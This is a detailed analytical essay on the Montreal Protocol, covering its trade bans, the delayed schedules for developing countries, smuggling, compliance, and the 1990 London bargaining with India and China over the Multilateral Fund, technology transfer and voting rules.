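South Korea is the best-known example of a country that joined because of the trade rules. It exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to the United States and Europe. Electronics factories relied on CFC solvents, so a ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened those sales.

Losing imported CFCs was a smaller worry for South Korea. Its own production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. The prospect of aid does not explain its decision to join well either, because early estimates put the cost of adapting far above what it could expect from the Multilateral Fund. South Korea acceded in February 1992 and later agreed, at the other parties' request, not to draw on the fund.

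The dates also support the trade explanation. South Korea joined three months before the list of restricted products took effect and almost a year before the general export ban. But the parties had not yet decided whether to restrict goods made with CFCs, the question that mattered most for South Korea's electronics. Nearly two years after it joined, they decided not to. If South Korea joined mainly to protect its electronics exports, it was responding to a possible restriction that the parties never imposed.

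South Korea had other reasons to join. The OECD mentions public concern about ozone, technical help, the ten-year delay and signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning CFCs, but it doesn't try to separate their effects. One obstacle was that the country's consumption per head was close to the limit for Article 5 treatment. At the London meeting, a delegate from an unnamed developing country outside the treaty complained that his country's consumption left it awkwardly between the rules for developed and developing countries. South Korea attended as a non-party and fits the description. After it joined, the parties moved it out of the Article 5 group and then, in 1994, back in.

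The trade rules brought South Korea into the treaty, but its use of CFCs and halons did not fall immediately. It consumed 13,100 weighted tonnes in 1994, compared with 11,500 in 1986. The treaty's delayed schedule allowed this increase for a time.

Taiwan could not join because the Protocol is open to states and to regional organisations such as the European Community, and Taiwan is not a member of the UN, whose Secretary-General receives the instruments of accession. It therefore could not use the delayed schedule or draw on the fund. Like South Korea, it depended heavily on electronics exports to the United States and Europe, so it faced similar trade risks. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, its main centre for applied research, was among the observers in London in 1990.

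Taiwan phased out CFCs anyway, broadly on the timetable for developed countries. That is consistent with the idea that the trade rules could make a government cut CFCs even when it had nothing to gain from membership. It is weaker evidence than the South Korean case, because Taiwanese firms also had to follow their foreign customers, which were giving up CFC solvents.

It was unclear how Article 4 applied to Taiwan. The exemption in Article 4(8) is for a "State not party to this Protocol", and most governments would not have wanted to call Taiwan a state. Taiwan does not appear in any of the titles listed in UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*. Some lawmakers used another category for such cases. The European Community's later regulation on ozone-depleting substances has an article on trade with "a territory not covered by the Protocol", separate from its *Article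 7. Imports of controlled substances from third countries*.

### Did the bans break free-trade rules?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, appears to forbid the trade bans that Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires. Under GATT Article I, a member that gives an advantage to one country's product must give it to the same product from every other member. The Protocol bans imports of CFC-12 from non-parties but allows imports of the identical chemical from parties. GATT Article XI also prohibits most bans on imports and exports.

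The usual defense of these restrictions relies on the exceptions in GATT Article XX. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (g) covers the conservation of natural resources that can run out, provided the country also restricts its own production or consumption. Under either paragraph, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions or serve as disguised protection for domestic industry.

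The Protocol's negotiators considered this before they wrote the bans. The officials in Vienna provisionally concluded that paragraph (b), and possibly paragraph (g), would permit the bans if the parties could show that they were not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several experts thought there would be no discrimination if non-parties that met the treaty's limits could trade freely. The UNEP draft included an exemption of this kind in brackets, which became Article 4(8).

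The exemption helps because it ties the bans to a country's conduct and not only to its membership, but it does so imperfectly. Two developing countries might use the same amount of CFCs per head when only one has joined the treaty. The party could keep trading during its ten-year delay, while the non-party would have to meet the cuts in Article 2 at once to receive the same treatment. The non-party could have argued that it was being punished for not joining.

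The bans could also have been challenged as not "necessary". Earlier GATT panels had held that a trade measure was not necessary if a government could reasonably have used another that conflicted less with the rules. A complainant might have argued that the fund was a gentler way to bring countries into the treaty. The parties could have replied that the bans were part of a package that also included money and extra time, and that a large majority of governments had accepted the whole package on scientific advice. The OECD lists both points among those that might count in the parties' favour.

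Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that trade restrictions would work as well in a climate treaty, where powerful ones may lack both credibility and legitimacy. CFCs were a narrower target, because the parties could list the main products containing them in six categories. Even so, the parties gave up on restricting trade in goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them.

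No government challenged Article 4's trade bans under the GATT or its successor, the World Trade Organization, so no trade panel ever ruled on them. India and South Korea were GATT members and could have complained while they were outside the Protocol, but both joined it instead. By 1997 only 24 states remained outside. They had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

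## Delayed schedules for developing countries

The trade bans put countries outside the treaty at a disadvantage, and Article 5 made joining easier for developing countries by letting them delay cuts in CFCs and halons for years. Most parties joined on these terms. In UNEP's report on data for 1997, 127 countries had Article 5 status and 41 did not.

### How Article 5 works

To qualify for a delayed schedule, a country had to be a developing country, a term the Protocol does not define, and consume less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per head a year. Under the 1987 text, it could meet the consumption limit on the day the treaty took effect for it or at any time until the start of 1999, so a developing country that consumed too much when it joined could still qualify by reducing its consumption.

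A developing country that qualified for the delayed schedule had ten extra years to meet each limit, "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". In the meantime, it could increase its consumption of the controlled substances to at most 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

When the limits began, a developing country's baseline was its average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower. Developed countries used their 1986 level.

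For example, a country of 10 million people had a ceiling of 3,000 weighted tonnes, even if it had consumed only 1,000 in 1990. If its consumption averaged 2,000 tonnes in 1995–1997, that average became its baseline and its limit from July 1999. If it averaged 3,500 tonnes, it had exceeded the ceiling, and its baseline was 3,000.

The London meeting added a ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person for the chemicals it brought into the treaty, with a baseline from 1998–2000. A later revision gave Article 5 parties a separate production baseline, also from 1995–1997, according to UNEP's *Article 5*.

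### The two timetables

The 1987 treaty required these limits on CFCs:

| Consumption allowed, as a share of baseline | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 80% | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| 50% | July 1998 | July 2008 |

The London meeting replaced the last two steps with a complete phase-out. Developed countries later brought their own dates forward again, but Article 5 parties did not have to follow. Any tightening after London would apply to them only after a review of their situation, due by 1995. When the parties held that review in Vienna, they gave Article 5 countries the London schedule with ten years added, as UNEP's *Annex I* records. UNEP's *Annex A* gives the dates as finally adopted:

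| Consumption allowed, as a share of baseline | Developed countries, London 1990 | Developed countries, final | Article 5 parties, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% | 1995 | – | 2005 |
| 25% | – | 1994 | – |
| 15% | 1997 | – | 2007 |
| 0% | 2000 | 1996 | 2010 |

Developing countries had ten years longer than developed countries to meet the freeze and fourteen years longer to complete the final phase-out. Both groups could request exemptions to cover essential uses after their phase-out dates.

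### The ceiling for India and China

The limit of 0.3 kilograms per person allowed a very large total for the two most populous countries, because in 1990 China had about 1,135 million people and India about 870 million.

| Country | Ceiling at 1990 population (weighted tonnes) | Consumption in 1986 (unweighted tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 261,000 | less than 28,500 |
| China | 340,500 | less than 46,500 |
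| Both | 601,500 | less than 75,000 |

The last column gives upper bounds. China had sent no data by 1991, so UNEP used an estimate. Its estimates for China and 18 other countries totalled 46,461 tonnes. India's incomplete figures were part of the 28,482 tonnes reported by countries outside the treaty.

India and China together could have consumed 601,500 weighted tonnes without exceeding the ceiling. That was 48 per cent of the world's 1986 production of CFCs and halons, which UNEP puts at about 1,256,000 weighted tonnes. The ceiling also rose as their populations grew.

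The founding core worried about India and China because the growth the treaty allowed them could have cancelled most of the developed countries' cuts. Halving CFC consumption, as the 1987 treaty required, would have cut developed countries' use by about 459,000 weighted tonnes a year. All the Article 5 countries together consumed about 174,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986. Even if India and China had accounted for all of that, growth to their ceilings would have cancelled 93 per cent of the reduction.

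This was a worst case, since China's consumption would have had to grow by about 17 per cent a year from 1986 to reach its ceiling by 1999. But world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had grown even faster between 1934 and 1974, by about 20 per cent a year. Outside the treaty, India and China would have faced no ceiling. UNEP's Executive Director told the London meeting that such countries needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase" of their development, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

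At the London meeting, a delegate from a developing country objected to the same ceiling as unfair. The delegate complained that the quota on the country's industries had forced it to turn investors away, and that developing countries had to keep to a level 70 per cent below that of developed ones. The 70 per cent figure is about right for western Europe, where the level was roughly 1 kilogram per head, but it understates the gap with the United States.

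The 1987 cuts would not have closed the gap in consumption per person. After halving their consumption, Americans would still have used about 0.65 kilograms each. An Article 5 country would also have had to halve its baseline, limiting it to at most 0.15 kilograms per person from 2008. If it had averaged only 0.04 kilograms in 1995–1997, which was closer to what most developing countries consumed, its limit would have been 0.02. India's representative said in London that provisions in the original text discriminated against developing countries.

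The London meeting kept the 0.3 kilogram ceiling but required every country to reach zero eventually. This made the difference in consumption per head between developed and developing countries temporary, and in its last fourteen years the difference favoured developing countries.

### Countries between the categories

A small difference in consumption could decide whether a developing country got an extra ten years. A developing country of 40 million people qualified if it consumed 11,600 weighted tonnes, or 0.29 kilograms per head. If it consumed 12,400 tonnes, or 0.31 kilograms per head, it had to follow the schedule for developed countries unless it cut back.

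The parties moved South Korea out of the Article 5 group and then back in. It consumed about 0.29 kilograms per head in 1994, just below the limit. Bahrain and Brunei were also just below the limit in 1997, at 0.295 and 0.287 kilograms.

Other developing countries were far above the ceiling. According to UNEP's figures, Singapore, Malta and the United Arab Emirates each consumed more than 1 kilogram per head in 1986. The per-head ceiling allowed them little total consumption because their populations were small, and Singapore also had a lot of industry. To qualify for the delayed schedule, Singapore would have had to cut its consumption by more than 80 per cent before 1999, a deeper cut than the 1987 treaty required of the United States.

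Low consumption did not qualify a country for the delayed schedule unless the parties also treated it as developing. Ukraine and Uzbekistan consumed only about 0.1 kilograms per head in 1986, but UNEP lists both among the countries without Article 5 status, so they had a 1986 baseline and the earlier deadlines.

### A baseline that rewarded growth

Countries cannot inflate a baseline set in the past. When governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, no one could change how much CFC a country had consumed in 1986. But Article 5 parties knew their baseline years eight years in advance, and every tonne they added to their consumption in those baseline years raised their later limits.

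The final timetable shows how much this was worth. An Article 5 party could consume its full baseline for five and a half years from July 1999, half of it for two years and 15 per cent for three. One extra tonne in the baseline therefore allowed this much extra consumption:

5.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.15 = 6.95 tonnes

A country that consumed an extra tonne in each of the three baseline years, 1995–1997, raised its average by one tonne. In return for those three extra tonnes, it could consume almost seven more later. The ceiling limited how far South Korea could raise its average but hardly constrained India or China, whose consumption could grow several times over before reaching it.

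The incentive to raise baselines was stronger under the 1987 text, which would have let a country keep half of its baseline permanently. After London, a government that encouraged new CFC factories in order to raise its baseline would have had to close or convert them by 2010. Foreign buyers were also giving up products that relied on CFCs, so the extra allowance was worth less to exporters.

Past baselines aren't completely safe either, because countries may see a treaty coming. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for signs that producers had raised output before 1987 to get a higher baseline. They modelled two players, the United States and the other main producers as a group (mostly European and Japanese), each choosing its output in response to the other's.

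| Period | Extra US output per extra tonne elsewhere | Extra output elsewhere per extra US tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

The American response weakened while that of the other producers strengthened. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that strategic behaviour added a net 200,000 tonnes of CFCs in the years before Montreal, about 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made. They can't tell whether the producers really made more CFCs or only did so "on paper".

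The estimate probably overstates the effect of the coming treaty. It compares 1983–1987 with the years before 1975, but most of the change had happened by 1982, when there were no negotiated limits to prepare for. The American spray-can ban of 1978 could explain much of that earlier change. The later shift, from 1.69 to 1.78, is small, and the model uses only 30 years of data.

Even so, the parties kept setting developing countries' baselines in future years. For HCFCs, the less harmful gases that replaced many CFCs, the baseline years were 2009 and 2010. For HFCs, they are 2020–2022 or 2024–2026, depending on the country.

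### What developing countries did in the 1990s

The Article 5 countries did not expand their consumption in the way the founding core had feared. UNEP's figures, in weighted tonnes, cover the group as a whole:

| | 1986 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC consumption | 131,023 | 139,908 | +7% |
| CFC production | 56,068 | 110,080 | +96% |
| Halon consumption | 42,601 | 46,520 | +9% |
| Halon production | 11,290 | 49,467 | +338% |

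Consumption grew more slowly than population. In 1997 it averaged about 0.04 kilograms per person for CFCs and halons together, a seventh of the ceiling. Trends varied widely between countries. Bangladesh's CFC consumption more than quadrupled, from 177 to 832 weighted tonnes, while Brazil's fell by 11 per cent and Algeria's by 73 per cent.

Production, by contrast, nearly doubled for CFCs and more than quadrupled for halons. Among the seven CFC producers that reported for 1986, 1996 and 1997, output rose even faster, from about 44,000 to 110,000 weighted tonnes.

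Most of the new CFC output replaced imports. Article 5 countries made 43 per cent of the CFCs they consumed in 1986 and 79 per cent in 1997. As factories in developed countries closed, those in developing countries took over their customers. This shift added much less to world CFC use than to developing countries' production, but it created new plants that someone would later have to pay to close.

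These figures are weak evidence of baseline gaming. If many governments had tried to raise their baselines, consumption should have jumped in 1995–1997, but it fell by 1 per cent between 1996 and 1997. Substitutes were available by then, though, and consumption might have fallen faster if the baseline had been set from years already past, so that governments gained nothing by waiting.

The delay did limited damage because the countries that received it consumed so little. Using 1997 consumption as an approximate baseline, they were allowed to consume a total of about 970,000 weighted tonnes between the 1999 freeze and the 2010 phase-out, which is less than the world consumed in 1986 alone.

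### Supplies from developed countries

A ten-year delay would have been of little use to a country that imported its CFCs if every foreign factory closed. The 1987 treaty therefore allowed extra production for the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. The London version let each producer in a developed country make up to 15 per cent of its 1986 output for this purpose, even after the country's own phase-out. A developing country that still could not get enough could notify the treaty's secretariat, and the parties would have to consider its case.

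The allowance also gave importing countries less reason to build CFC plants. But it was generous, since 15 per cent of developed countries' 1986 output was about 150,000 weighted tonnes, more than the Article 5 countries consumed from all sources in 1997. Actual production was much lower, at 47,541 weighted tonnes, and not all of it went to developing countries. Russia made 14,732 and consumed 10,986, although the limit for developed countries had been zero since 1996 except for essential uses. The European Community made about 33,500, including 14,844 in the Netherlands, and consumed 9,152.

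The parties later based the allowance on what each country had produced for developing countries in 1995–1997. According to UNEP's *Article 2A*, producers had to reduce it to 80 per cent in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005 and 15 per cent in 2007, and end it in 2010. This schedule roughly matched the cuts in demand, so a country still allowed to consume CFCs could find a legal supplier.

### Smuggling

The two timetables also created a black market. After 1996, developed countries could no longer make or import new CFCs for ordinary uses, but many of their cars and refrigerators still used CFC-12, which factories in China, India and Russia could supply cheaply. In the United States, a tax on CFCs had already widened the gap between the legal price and the price abroad, and customs officers found large quantities of CFCs being smuggled through Miami and other ports.

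Smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled. The treaty does not count recycled material as production, and customs officers have difficulty telling the two apart because they are the same chemical. Others declared their cargo as a legal gas, or said it was only passing through to a developing country.

Reported consumption doesn't measure how much smugglers moved. A cylinder that left China without an export record still counted as Chinese consumption. Smuggling could therefore make reported consumption too high in the country of origin and too low in the country that used the gas. In 1995–1997, it could even have raised the exporting country's baseline.

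The illegal market shrank as owners scrapped cars and refrigerators that needed CFC-12 and bought ones that used substitutes. The 2010 deadline later ended production at the legal factories that had supplied that market.

### How far countries met the 2010 deadline

Developing countries largely met the deadline for ending CFC production and consumption. China ended nearly all its CFC production in 2007 and India followed in 2008, both ahead of schedule. Small amounts continued under exemptions, mainly for asthma inhalers.

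Emissions continued after 2010 because the treaty limits supply, and old refrigerators and foam kept leaking. To detect violations, scientists look for emissions larger than these sources could produce.

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, which pointed to new production that no government had declared. Later measurements traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam factories using the chemical. Emissions fell after 2018. The episode showed that a country could report full compliance while some of its firms broke the rules, and that air samples could expose the violations.

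Emissions of most CFCs have declined steadily since 2010, but those of five less common ones have risen, Inside Climate News reports. Some come from factories that make HFCs, where CFCs can be a raw material or a by-product. These emissions don't necessarily break the treaty, because the London Amendment, reproduced in UNEP's *Annex II*, excludes from "production" any CFCs that are entirely used up in making other chemicals.

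## What India and China won in London in 1990

The ten-year delay gave developing countries time to replace CFCs but no money to do it with, and the two largest, China and India, stayed outside the treaty. In January 1988, four months after Montreal, the U.S. Department of State sent its embassies in Beijing and New Delhi a cable, *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1988), asking what stood in the way. The cable offered no money but suggested arguments for joining: the danger was real, substitutes existed for some uses, developing countries had the ten-year delay, trade bans were coming, and neither country should want to look like a "pollution haven".

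### What the two governments objected to

Both governments held that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. When the treaty opened for signature, developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of all CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). India and China together consumed less than 7 per cent of the world's CFCs and halons in 1986.

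They also expected to need far more of these chemicals. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* (1992) reports that fewer than one Chinese family in ten had a refrigerator. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environment agency, who accepted that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer failed, because they were a fifth of humanity. He added that the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals anyway. The treaty's ceiling on consumption per head strengthened this objection.

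Substitutes were expensive. CFC-11 cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while HFC-134a was forecast to cost $3 a pound in 1994. The coolant itself was a small part of the problem, since the substitute would add $1.25 to the cost of filling a refrigerator that held half a pound. Talbot also considers the new equipment that substitutes required a major deterrent. Developing countries as a group put the cost of converting at $2 billion to $7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rich-Poor Breach Slows Ozone Accord* (1990).

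India worried most about who would own the replacements for CFCs. Western companies held patents on them, so they could decide who else made the chemicals and at what price. Indian officials feared depending on chemicals that their own industry could not produce. They were especially wary of HCFCs, which would replace CFCs for only a few decades. A country that adopted them might have to pay foreign firms for one technology and then pay again for its successor. Pfluger's account of India's views draws largely on the work of Sims, whose *The Unsheltering Sky* (1996) compares India's and China's decisions.

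This fear was also political. The few Indians who followed the ozone talks were suspicious of rich countries' motives. Pfluger quotes the activist Vandana Shiva, who saw in the treaty a "moral basis for green imperialism" that shifted the blame from DuPont to millions of poor users. An Indian minister who accepted Western money on Western terms could expect criticism from this group and little praise from anyone else.

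### From London to Helsinki

Britain hosted a conference called "Saving the Ozone Layer" in March 1989, and 123 countries attended. The programme in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, lists Liu Ming-Pu, China's environment commissioner, as a speaker in a session on the needs of developing countries. According to Talbot, Liu's message was that China would not take part without support. China proposed an international fund, paid for entirely by industrialised countries, and wanted them to supply the costlier substitutes "free of charge". India gave a similar warning.

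Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and host, closed the conference by saying that new institutions "would only distract us", according to the text of her speech published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. She instead wanted more countries to sign the Protocol and more support for UNEP, to which Britain was doubling its contribution.

UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, tried again in May, when the treaty's members held their first meeting, in Helsinki. He asked them for a clear commitment to a fund, and developing countries backed him. Britain, the United States and several other industrialised countries preferred to use existing aid arrangements, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *International Climate Fund to Save Ozone Gets Lukewarm Reception*. The meeting set up a working group instead.

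Over the following year, most rich governments came to accept the idea of financial aid. By the spring of 1990, European Community ministers agreed to support it but disagreed about how to divide the cost. Some wanted each country to pay in proportion to the CFCs it made and used, but they settled on the scale the UN uses for its members' dues.

### The American reversal

The United States held out longest. At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in May 1990, its delegates said they would oppose any requirement for additional aid, arguing that the World Bank already had enough money. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, and Richard Darman, the budget director, had shaped this position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls*. It angered developing countries and close American allies. Thatcher, whose own government had rejected the idea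 of additional aid a year earlier, was among those who urged President Bush to change his position.

On 15 June, five days before the final round of talks began in London, Sununu announced that the United States would support a fund after all. He said the proposal met certain conditions. Talbot lists three of them:

- Scientific evidence had to establish what was depleting the ozone layer.
- There had to be strong evidence that the fund would deal with the problem.
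- The costs had to be reasonable and predictable.

American officials feared that paying to address one environmental problem would commit them to paying for others, so they chose conditions for payment that ozone could meet and global warming, in their view, could not. One official worried about putting "a siphon into the U.S. Treasury", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating*.

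Fear of setting a precedent explains the American resistance better than the cost, which can hardly have been the obstacle. The American share would be at most $60 million over three years, while the EPA had estimated that other countries' compliance would bring Americans more than $2 trillion in extra benefits. Even a thousandth of that estimate would be more than 30 times the payment. The final text addressed the fear of a precedent in Article 10(10), which states that the financial mechanism is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Talbot notes that most delegates, including Americans, still thought they had set an important precedent.

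With this obstacle gone, the talks that opened on 20 June turned to how much money would be provided and who would control it. China's delegates estimated that complying would cost about $40 million for the first three years, close to Tolba's own figure. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, was harder to satisfy, comparing an allocation of $40 million for India with the $600 million it might cost to re-equip the country's industry. When ministers arrived on 27 June, India said it would not sign unless the industrialised countries accepted conditions that they opposed.

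The parties also had to agree on how fast to make their own cuts. The European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union wanted more time. According to Talbot, the Community would accept 2000 if developing countries could be induced to sign.

India and China negotiated without a vote, because they were among the 42 non-parties at the meeting and only the 54 parties present could adopt the new terms. Their bargaining power came from the option of staying out of the protocol.

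### A fund that had to cover the cost

The 1987 promise was vague, but the new Article 10 required the parties to create a financial mechanism, including a Multilateral Fund, that "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries covered by Article 5 (UNEP, *The London Amendment*, 1990).

The word "all" mattered because aid donors often pay only part of a project's cost. Under Article 10, a developing country could ask for the full extra cost of giving up CFCs. But the word "agreed" protected donors, because someone other than the country's own government had to accept each cost as genuine.

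Article 10 also required contributions to be "additional to other financial transfers" to the same countries. The United States had resisted this in Geneva, where it wanted to use money the World Bank already had. If a donor gave a country $50 million a year for schools and roads, it was not supposed to cut that to $45 million and put the other $5 million into the ozone fund.

Additionality is difficult to check because nobody can observe what a government would have given if the fund did not exist. A government that reduces its school aid can say that it would have done so anyway. Several donors assured the London meeting that their contributions would not affect their other aid, but the amendment provides no baseline for testing those assurances.

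Developing countries cared as much about who would control the money. The United States demanded a permanent seat on the governing committee because it would pay a quarter of the total. Stephen Yong of Malaysia replied that developing countries would not accept "environmental colonialism in whatever form it may appear".

The parties settled on an Executive Committee of fourteen, seven from developing countries under Article 5 and seven from the others. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. Seven recipients voting together would therefore still need the votes of four donors, and vice versa. The committee's terms of reference, in UNEP's report of the meeting, include no permanent seat for the United States, although Talbot reports that it won one. Each group picks its own members. The donors picked the United States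 for the first committee and could be expected to keep doing so.

### A budget that grew with membership

The parties gave the fund $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and allowed it to grow by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The text named no countries, but Talbot and others understood the extra money to be for China and India. Each country's share was probably $40 million, which was China's own estimate of its costs and the allocation that Gandhi called insufficient.

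Britain made its offer in the same form. Thatcher told the meeting that it would contribute at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The lower figure was close to Britain's assessed share of the basic budget, and the higher one was a little above its share of the full $240 million. The table shows the six largest contributors' shares of both totals under the agreed scale.

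| Contributor | Share | Basic budget, 3 years ($m) | With the extra $80m ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Japan | 13.4% | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Soviet Union | 11.8% | 18.8 | 28.2 |
| West Germany | 9.5% | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| France | 7.4% | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Britain | 5.7% | 9.2 | 13.7 |

The United States benefited from the choice of scale. It accounted for roughly 32 per cent of developed countries' consumption in 1986, so it would have owed about $51 million of the basic budget under a scale based on consumption, instead of $40 million. The Community's members together paid nearly 35 per cent, a few points more than their share of consumption.

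Tying the budget to membership meant that donors did not have to pay for cuts in China and India until those countries had bound themselves to make them, which made the money easier to defend at home. It also protected the funding of developing countries that had already joined. If the budget had stayed at $160 million and China and India had each taken $40 million, only half would have remained for everyone else, and Brazil, Mexico and Egypt would have had reason to hope that China and India stayed out.

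Most developing countries thought the $240 million total was too small. They pointed out that taxes on CFCs would raise $8 billion over the next five years, which made the sum look "insignificant". *Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theory analysis, likewise argues that developing countries failed to exploit a strong bargaining position over payments.

The sums lend some support to that view, but they are not directly comparable. The estimate of $2 billion to $7 billion covered the whole conversion of developing countries' industries, while the $240 million covered only three years, long before those countries had to make any cuts. The duty to pay under Article 10 continued after the first budget ran out. A negotiator might reasonably accept a small first instalment in return for a promise to cover all agreed costs.

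Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, offers another explanation for India's restraint. He argues that its policymakers felt constrained by the country's economic weakness, accepted that every state had an interest in protecting the global environment, and were sometimes unsure what India's interests were, so they did not treat their cooperation purely as a bargaining chip. His account fits the moderate outcome better than it fits the threats India made beforehand.

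### Technology, and the patents that stayed in place

India and China both said that money was not enough and that they would join only if they could get the new technology. The parties responded with Article 10A, which requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available safe substitutes reach developing countries quickly and that the transfers take place "under fair and most favourable conditions".

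The article obliges governments only to try to transfer technology, which in most cases they did not own. According to William Reilly, the head of the EPA, chemical companies had spent about $3 billion on research in the United States alone. They feared that a factory in India or China, with no research costs to recover, would use their designs to undercut them. Western governments refused to relax patent rights and argued that doing so would weaken international agreements on intellectual property.

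Gandhi thought governments could do more. She said they could sell the technology, change their laws, or "change your patent rights". A delegate from another developing country argued that developed countries had found ways to restrict the transfer of technology that destroyed ozone, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of technology that protected it. The comparison was slightly unfair, because a government can more easily forbid a company to export something than force it to sell. Still, a government can compel a patent owner to license an invention if its laws allow, and no developed country offered to do this in London.

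The fund narrowed the dispute but did not end it. The costs it can cover include patents, designs and the extra cost of royalties, so an Indian manufacturer that found a willing seller could ask the fund to pay the licence fee. If the patent owner refused to sell, or demanded more than the fund would accept, the manufacturer had no claim against anyone, even under Article 10A.

Some companies proposed joint ventures to make substitutes in India. DuPont wanted control of the technology and safety standards in any such venture, and payment for its part. India in turn offered partnerships to foreign firms that could export substitutes to other developing countries. These proposals would have put factories in India, which addressed part of its worry about supply, but would have left the knowledge with foreign companies.

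Indian critics later judged technology transfer a failure. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, an assessment of the treaty's first decade, calls it largely a "non-starter". It argues that the fund's way of appraising projects could not handle the cost of buying technology from firms that wanted to keep their monopolies and trade secrets. In 2000 the Indian magazine Down To Earth, in *Substance Abuse*, called the Protocol a "technology trap" for the country's industry. Both complaints are about what Indian firms had to buy from abroad and on what terms. India ended nearly all its CFC production ahead of the 2010 deadline, so the complaints don't show that a lack of technology kept it from giving up CFCs.

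### What happened if the help did not arrive

India distrusted the promise to take "every practicable step" because it gave little assurance that technology would be transferred. The parties kept this wording but added three paragraphs to Article 5 that linked recipients' obligations to the quality of the help they received.

Article 5(5) states that developing countries' capacity to meet the limits, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the money and technology provisions. This is very close to the position Gandhi later described to her parliament as India's own. But the wording reads as a statement of fact rather than a condition, so a country that received nothing would still have a limit to meet.

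Under Article 5(6), a developing country can notify the treaty's secretariat if it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the money or technology was inadequate. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting and "decide upon appropriate action". Article 5(7) bars anyone from starting non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

Suppose a developing country must freeze its CFC consumption in July 1999, but the fund has not yet paid to convert its largest refrigerator factory. The country consumes 1,100 weighted tonnes, 100 more than its limit. If it notifies the secretariat in September and the parties meet in December, it is safe from proceedings for those three months. At the meeting, the parties could speed up the payment, extend the protection, or do neither.

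Extending the protection requires a decision, and without consensus that decision needs a majority of donors as well as a majority of recipients. The donors could therefore let the suspension lapse, but they would have to do so in public, at a meeting called to examine whether they had met their own commitments.

The proceedings were mild, so suspending them spared a government little more than some embarrassment. The London meeting adopted a provisional procedure under which a committee of five parties looks into a suspected breach and seeks an "amicable resolution". The full meeting can then call for steps to restore compliance, including help for the country concerned.

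The three paragraphs mattered more for the pressure they put on rich donor countries. Developing countries had almost no cuts to make before July 1999, so the donors had most of a decade to pay. If the donors fell behind, dozens of governments would have a recognised excuse for missing the first limit.

### One vote for each group

Although the treaty was meant to end CFC consumption, its 1987 rule for tightening the limits gave more weight to countries that consumed more, so a country lost influence as it cut its use.

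The amendment removed the consumption test from Article 2(9). The two-thirds majority remained, but it now had to include a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The same rule applied to decisions about the fund and to appeals under Article 5(6).

The membership in June 1990 shows how much this changed. The scale of contributions lists 23 developing countries that owed the fund nothing and 35 states that had to pay. Suppose that all 58 voted, and that the 35 contributors wanted a faster phase-out:

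| Rule | Votes needed in total | Developing countries they had to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| 1987: two-thirds, with half of consumption | 39 | 4 |
| 1990: two-thirds, with a majority of each group | 39 | 12 |

The contributors accounted for more than enough consumption to satisfy the old rule, so they would have needed the support of only four developing members to impose new limits on all of them. Under the new rule they needed twelve. This gave developing countries a veto as a bloc, but neither India nor China gained its own, because each would count as a single vote in the group.

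In exchange, the United States and the Community gave up their joint veto. They now had 13 votes, counting the Community's twelve members, but needed 18 to deny a majority in their group, so they could block a proposal only with help from other rich countries.

The new rule came to protect the donors as membership grew. By 1997, three-quarters of the parties were developing countries under Article 5. If decisions had required only a two-thirds majority, these countries could have set the treaty's limits and the size of the fund without any donor's consent. Because the rule also required a majority within each group, they needed the support of at least 21 of the 41 other parties.

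### What the delegates said, and when their countries joined

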